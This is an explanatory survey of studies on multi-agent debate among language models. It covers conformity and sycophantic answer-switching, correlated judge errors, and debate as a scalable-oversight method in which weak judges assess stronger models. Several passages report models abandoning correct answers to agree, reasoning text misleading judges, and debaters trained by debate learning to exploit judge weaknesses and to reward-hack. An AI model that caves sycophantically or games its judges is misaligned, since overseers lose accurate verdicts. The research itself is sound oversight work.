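The random verdicts are better evidence that judges follow what they see. About 82% of them were "correct" verdicts, assigned regardless of the solution, and 89.5% of the judges' changes went towards the random majority. Part of this agreement is coincidence, because most of the solutions actually were correct.

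How often a model changes its answer when asked again depends on the model and the wording of the request. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of GPT-4o to re-answer 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies had disagreed. The copies changed 37.0% of their answers with no information about the others, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. Shu's 79.6% therefore can't serve as a standard correction for other debates.

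Seeing other agents' answers still had an effect beyond that of reconsidering alone. In 29.3% of the cases where GPT-4o kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, it switched to another copy's answer when it could see the others' choices. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Gains and losses also cancelled out in the group's vote, which was as accurate after the agents reconsidered alone as after full debate.

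### What a split vote is worth

Shu's main concern is that debate makes it harder to tell which verdicts need checking. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 solutions, and 16 of those votes were split. After three rounds it was wrong on 22, and all of those votes were unanimous. A reviewer who checked only split votes would have found two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

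That person would also have had to review 176 solutions. The majority was wrong in 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, so a split alone was a weak sign of error on this set. A narrow split was a much better sign. Across all 600 first votes, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 solutions with a 4–3 vote and 85.5% of the rest. Checking only those 98 would have found about a third of the errors.

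The majority was right in 160 of the 176 split votes, so a dissenting judge that joined it usually corrected its verdict. This can make individual judges more accurate without changing the accuracy of the majority.

Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. One vote can reverse the majority of a seven-judge panel only when the panel splits 4–3. Before the debate, the panel split this way on only ten solutions, so the gain was bound to be small. The replacement corrected the verdict on two solutions before the debate and changed nothing after it.

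Shu lost 277 of the 600 solutions in the first debate round, and many of these had started with narrow votes. Of the lost solutions, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The first majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost solutions and 92.0% of the others. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, the pattern was the same, and unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but the usable set grew only from 291 to 298 solutions. The results therefore mostly describe easier cases, and it isn't clear whether debate would settle the contested ones as quickly.

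A smaller test on mathematics problems gave a similar result. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from 1 to 7 out of 141.

### Do the arguments matter?

The extra 4.3 points in Shu's study suggest that reasons add little once a judge has seen the others' verdicts. Other experiments found a larger effect. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from one invented peer and varied what came with it. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, because the researchers chose 500 cases on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead.

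| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible argument misled all three models the most. It was also the longest message, but length can't fully explain the effect, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer less often with the longer general text than with the answer alone. So the models respond to an argument's content, even when the argument is false.

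The number of peers on each side also had a large effect. When Hao and colleagues used the answer key to set the answers of four peers, GPT-4o was right 14.0% of the time with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct peer rarely prevailed, although that is when debate could do better than a vote.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effects of answers and reasons separately. They ran debates among three copies of one model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. For Qwen agents, they calculated how a message from a disagreeing peer shifted the odds between the agent's own answer and the peer's. On average, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds in the peer's favour by about 1.8, the peer's reasoning without its final line by 3.7, and the full message by 7.

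This doesn't contradict Shu's result, because the odds can shift a lot without changing the verdict. Removing the final line also doesn't fully hide the answer, since the reasoning usually reveals it.

Many of the explanations in a debate transcript may justify a choice that the agent had already made, which makes them weak evidence of what persuaded it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answer and made them choose after reading the messages but before writing anything. The forced choice already matched the later answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma, compared with 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6% when the agents reconsidered without seeing any peers.

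The peer's label also affected the agents. Describing the peer's track record as strong rather than poor shifted all three models more than describing the peer as a professor rather than a member of the public. Shu's debates avoided this influence by leaving the names out.

### Correct answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right when they debated each other. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them to earn as many points as possible, with one point for each correct answer, didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong and in many cases increased them.

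Counts like these depend on how many answers were right at the start, because a group that is mostly right has more correct answers to lose. Hao and colleagues therefore compared cases in which the same number of peers supported the agent's first answer. When copies of GPT-4o saw only one another's answers, they were somewhat more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one (33.1% of the time) than from a correct answer to a wrong one (24.4%).

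Some researchers blame sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree too readily with others. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how often debates that began in disagreement, with at least one agent right, failed to end in agreement on the right answer. The rate was 55% to 86% with two agents and no judge, and 27% to 52% with three agents. These figures include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing, so they don't measure only how often agents gave up the right answer.

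GPT-5-mini also rated how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Across the debates on everyday knowledge, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. But GPT-5-mini was prompted to count an unexplained switch towards another agent's answer as a sign of sycophancy, so some of the correlation comes from measuring the same behaviour twice.

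Yao and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions, which is a better test of cause and effect. The instructions had eight levels, from a "troublemaker" told to disagree where warranted to a "peacemaker" told to keep the harmony. In debates between two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87% and was lowest when both were peacemakers. When Qwen debated Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% and was highest when both were troublemakers. In several other set-ups, a mixture of the two personas did best. The differences are small, and because each search covered 45 or 81 combinations, some of the best results may be due to chance.

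### More agreement on wrong answers

Batra and colleagues also had the same agents reconsider their answers alone for as many rounds as they debated. Debate was more accurate than a vote over their first answers by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points for Llama, which could be chance. But all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone. This happened on 9.8% of questions rather than 6.6% for Qwen, and on 19.2% rather than 11.8% for Llama. For Gemma, the share was 3.6 points higher after debate.

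The group's accuracy didn't fall, so these weren't mostly new mistakes. Debate mainly removed dissent. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, whether or not that answer was right.

One way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. It follows from Laddha and colleagues' variance formula that n voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

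n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. After twelve rounds on questions where the first answers had differed, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that had reconsidered alone.

Larger groups can conform too. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and conformity was high even when each agent saw only two others. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone and was no more accurate. In the worst case, the accuracy of the final vote was 32.3 points below the share of problems on which at least one agent had the right answer. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, though, which no voting rule could reliably pick out.

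### Agreeing without changing position

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested this with 50 survey questions on political and social issues, which have no correct answer. Groups of two or three models first answered separately, then replied to one another. Each time, a model stated how much it agreed with the message it was replying to and gave its current answer to the survey question. The groups used three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines.

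Instructions about tone greatly changed how often models said they agreed. Depending on the group, models strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to test each position and avoid easy agreement. A separate judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the replies without seeing the models' own agreement ratings and gave the same rating 82% to 92% of the time, so the difference also appeared in the text.

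The models rarely changed their answers. In the two-model debates, they switched to another option in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Across all the groups, their last answer matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

In one exchange, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but challenged two of its reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and revised its explanation but kept its answer.

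Qian also secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's central conclusion. The share of replies in which the other model strongly agreed fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Qwen rated its earlier explanation lower after the forced opposition (5.54 out of 7) than after neutral filler text (6.76).

Many of the models may have started with the same answer, which would give them little reason to switch. Even without any instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with most of the messages they received. Models switched in 55% to 100% of the cases where they strongly agreed with an objection to their own view, but each type of group had only 16 to 20 such cases. A program that runs a panel should therefore ask for a new verdict in every round instead of inferring one from how agreeable a reply sounds.

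### Which votes to use in a ranking

When debate removes disagreement among judges, it can distort the strengths that a program calculates from their verdicts. Suppose seven judges vote 4–3 for sky answer A over B, and 7–0 for C over D. Fitted to the first vote alone, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead of B by 0.29, which means that A should win 57% of the time. If a debate turns the 4–3 vote into 7–0, the gap becomes as large as the software allows, just like the gap between C and D. A still ranks above B, but the strengths no longer show that the two were almost level.

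The program should therefore save each judge's verdict before the judge sees any others or reconsiders. It can then send close votes to a person or a test, and still use the verdict after the debate to decide the order. If all the judges agree after debating, the program shouldn't count their votes as separate evidence.

Even the first verdicts aren't fully independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula above, those ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

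Ignoring the errors that judges share can make a ranking look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system seemed significantly better until they accounted for shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A developer can use those estimates to widen the margins of error before deciding that one item ranks above another.

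## Do opposing advocates help a weaker judge find the truth?

In another kind of debate, an experimenter assigns opposite answers to two models, and each model defends its answer. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange without joining it and chooses between the answers. The judge is therefore making a pairwise comparison.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and if people can't check an answer, the training may reward whatever sounds right. An opponent could point out what the judge would miss. For instance, an advocate for sky answer D could dwell on the size of the oceans, but an advocate for answer A would point out that the sky is also blue over deserts.

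Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a set-up called consultancy. One model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback. The stand-in is pessimistic, since most assistants are right more than half the time. A second comparison, with the judge answering alone, shows whether the advocates help at all.

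### Early results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. They argued for three rounds over a question about the story, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
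| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model that could read the story itself answered correctly 92.5% of the time. Judges with a single adviser most often went wrong because the adviser was defending the wrong answer and they failed to get the key quotations from it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment with human judges, where advisers obscured the relevant evidence.

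Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Model judges did best when debaters could only quote, worse when they could both quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Free argument seems to have helped the debater defending the wrong answer more than their opponent.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also works when the judge has all the same information and is simply less capable. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser across the tasks, but the comparison with answering alone was much less favourable:

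| Judge | Debaters have a text the judge can't see | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so their arguments gave it little new information. Even on tasks where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, every judge did better when given the text itself than when given a debate about it.

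Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges with a single adviser mostly accepted its choice, right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges rejected far more of its wrong choices, but also some right ones. For questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with a single adviser. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

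### People and newer models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that they weren't viable.

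Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges were 507 people recruited online and eight language models. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again. By design, about half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft had ever flown reliably.

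| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |

The 16.3-point gain in the second row is statistically significant, but guessing could explain part of it. The group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% if its members had simply guessed again. But guessing would change right and wrong answers at the same rate, and 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong corrected themselves, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right changed to the wrong answer. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole gain.

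Two other experiments in the study, described below, also had people judge a debate alone before discussing it with others. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the gain than 16. The gain in the last row of the table could be due to chance.

The single adviser raised confidence by 16 points without raising accuracy. This is worrying for anyone who relies on one persuasive assistant and treats their own certainty as a sign that it is right. Confidence was more informative after a debate. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

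### Votes, discussion and forced agreement

Carro and colleagues also tried three ways of combining several judges after the debate: a vote without discussion, a discussion that could end in disagreement, and one that had to end in agreement. They tested the last method only on models.

People who had read the same debate were sorted into 72 voting groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest accuracy that people reached in the study. Most of the advantage over individuals is normal for majority voting, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time.

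Discussion didn't measurably improve accuracy. After groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, their individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence again rose by about 5 points.

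### The model judges

Most of the model judges already knew the answers:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also got worse. The paper's title refers to the change in accuracy, not final accuracy, since the five larger models were all far more accurate than people after the debate and had much less room to improve.

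To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues prompted each model with a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. This lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant and not far from the 10 points that people gained. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each changed by less than 2 points. The claim that "weaker AI models do not" is therefore too broad, even for this study.

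The assigned beliefs also make these results hard to interpret. The prompt told the judge to answer from a given perspective but to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept a false answer may have been playing its assigned role. Debate seems to have reinforced whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. With a single adviser, its accuracy instead fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false.

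The larger models also didn't grow more confident the way people did. With assigned beliefs, all five became less confident after a debate, even where they became more accurate. Without assigned beliefs, confidence barely changed except in Claude Sonnet 4, where it fell 1.4 points after a debate and 3.6 after hearing a single adviser.

In each panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two judges held one belief and the third held the other, so about half of the panels started with a majority for the wrong answer. Their final accuracy was 53.8% with a vote, 55.3% with a confidence-weighted vote and 50.0% with free discussion. Forced agreement did worst, lowering accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%, mainly because panels whose majority held the true belief were sometimes persuaded to choose the wrong answer. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges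 drawn from different models. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

### A long argument with no opponent

A judge can be shown one side of an argument outside a debate. For example, a developer might show it the reasoning a model wrote before answering, hoping for a better verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this with 500 factual questions in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Each judge saw a question and another model's answer, with or without the reasoning behind it, and replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct or "uncertain" if not.

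When Qwen3-8B judged answers by the larger Qwen3-32B, the reasoning raised the share of answers it accepted from 63.8% to 93.6%, while its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The next table shows the results for answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, of which 46.4% were correct.

| Judge | Accepted: answer only / with reasoning | Agreed with the truth: answer only / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
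| Qwen3-8B | 46.6% / 94.2% | 75.8% / 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% / 91.6% | 88.0% / 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% / 95.8% | 80.4% / 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% / 69.8% | 90.0% / 55.8% |

So the reasoning misled strong judges as well as weak ones. Strong judges coped better when the writer was a weaker model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged answers by Qwen3-8B, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement with the truth from 75.8% to 84.0%, apparently because it could spot the errors.

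Judges scored much higher with the reasoning on easy school mathematics, where about 95% of the answers were correct and a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything. On a harder set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised the share of answers it accepted from 70.7% to 92.1% and lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, before the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's acceptance fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, even though the answers were the same. The judges were evidently responding to how well the text flowed.

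The judges had to reply without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to mislead. The study also never had a second model attack the reasoning, so it shows the danger of one-sided argument but does not test whether debate would help.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

The case for debate depends on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Khan and colleagues found some support for this in a tournament of 20 debaters. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so judges of better debaters were more accurate. Single advisers, by contrast, improved most at defending wrong answers as they became more persuasive, and judges became less accurate. A more persuasive model may therefore be safer to listen to only when it has an opponent.

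Kenton and colleagues also found that all five of their debaters had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, but the advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill outside the hidden-text tasks. Part of the advantage may come from training models to be honest, which can make them poor liars. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and a model without honesty training might lie better.

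People who hear only one side don't seem to find truth much more persuasive than falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%. Truth had an advantage only when people were already confident in their first answer.

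An opponent can supply some of that missing feedback, but only if the judge can recognise a good objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In Khan and colleagues' study, verified quotations made good objections easier to recognise because the judge could trust the quotations without understanding anything else. A weak judge may have nothing comparable to rely on in a dispute over a long proof.

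These experiments all used existing models, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train models by having them debate. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did so. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, debate training made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.
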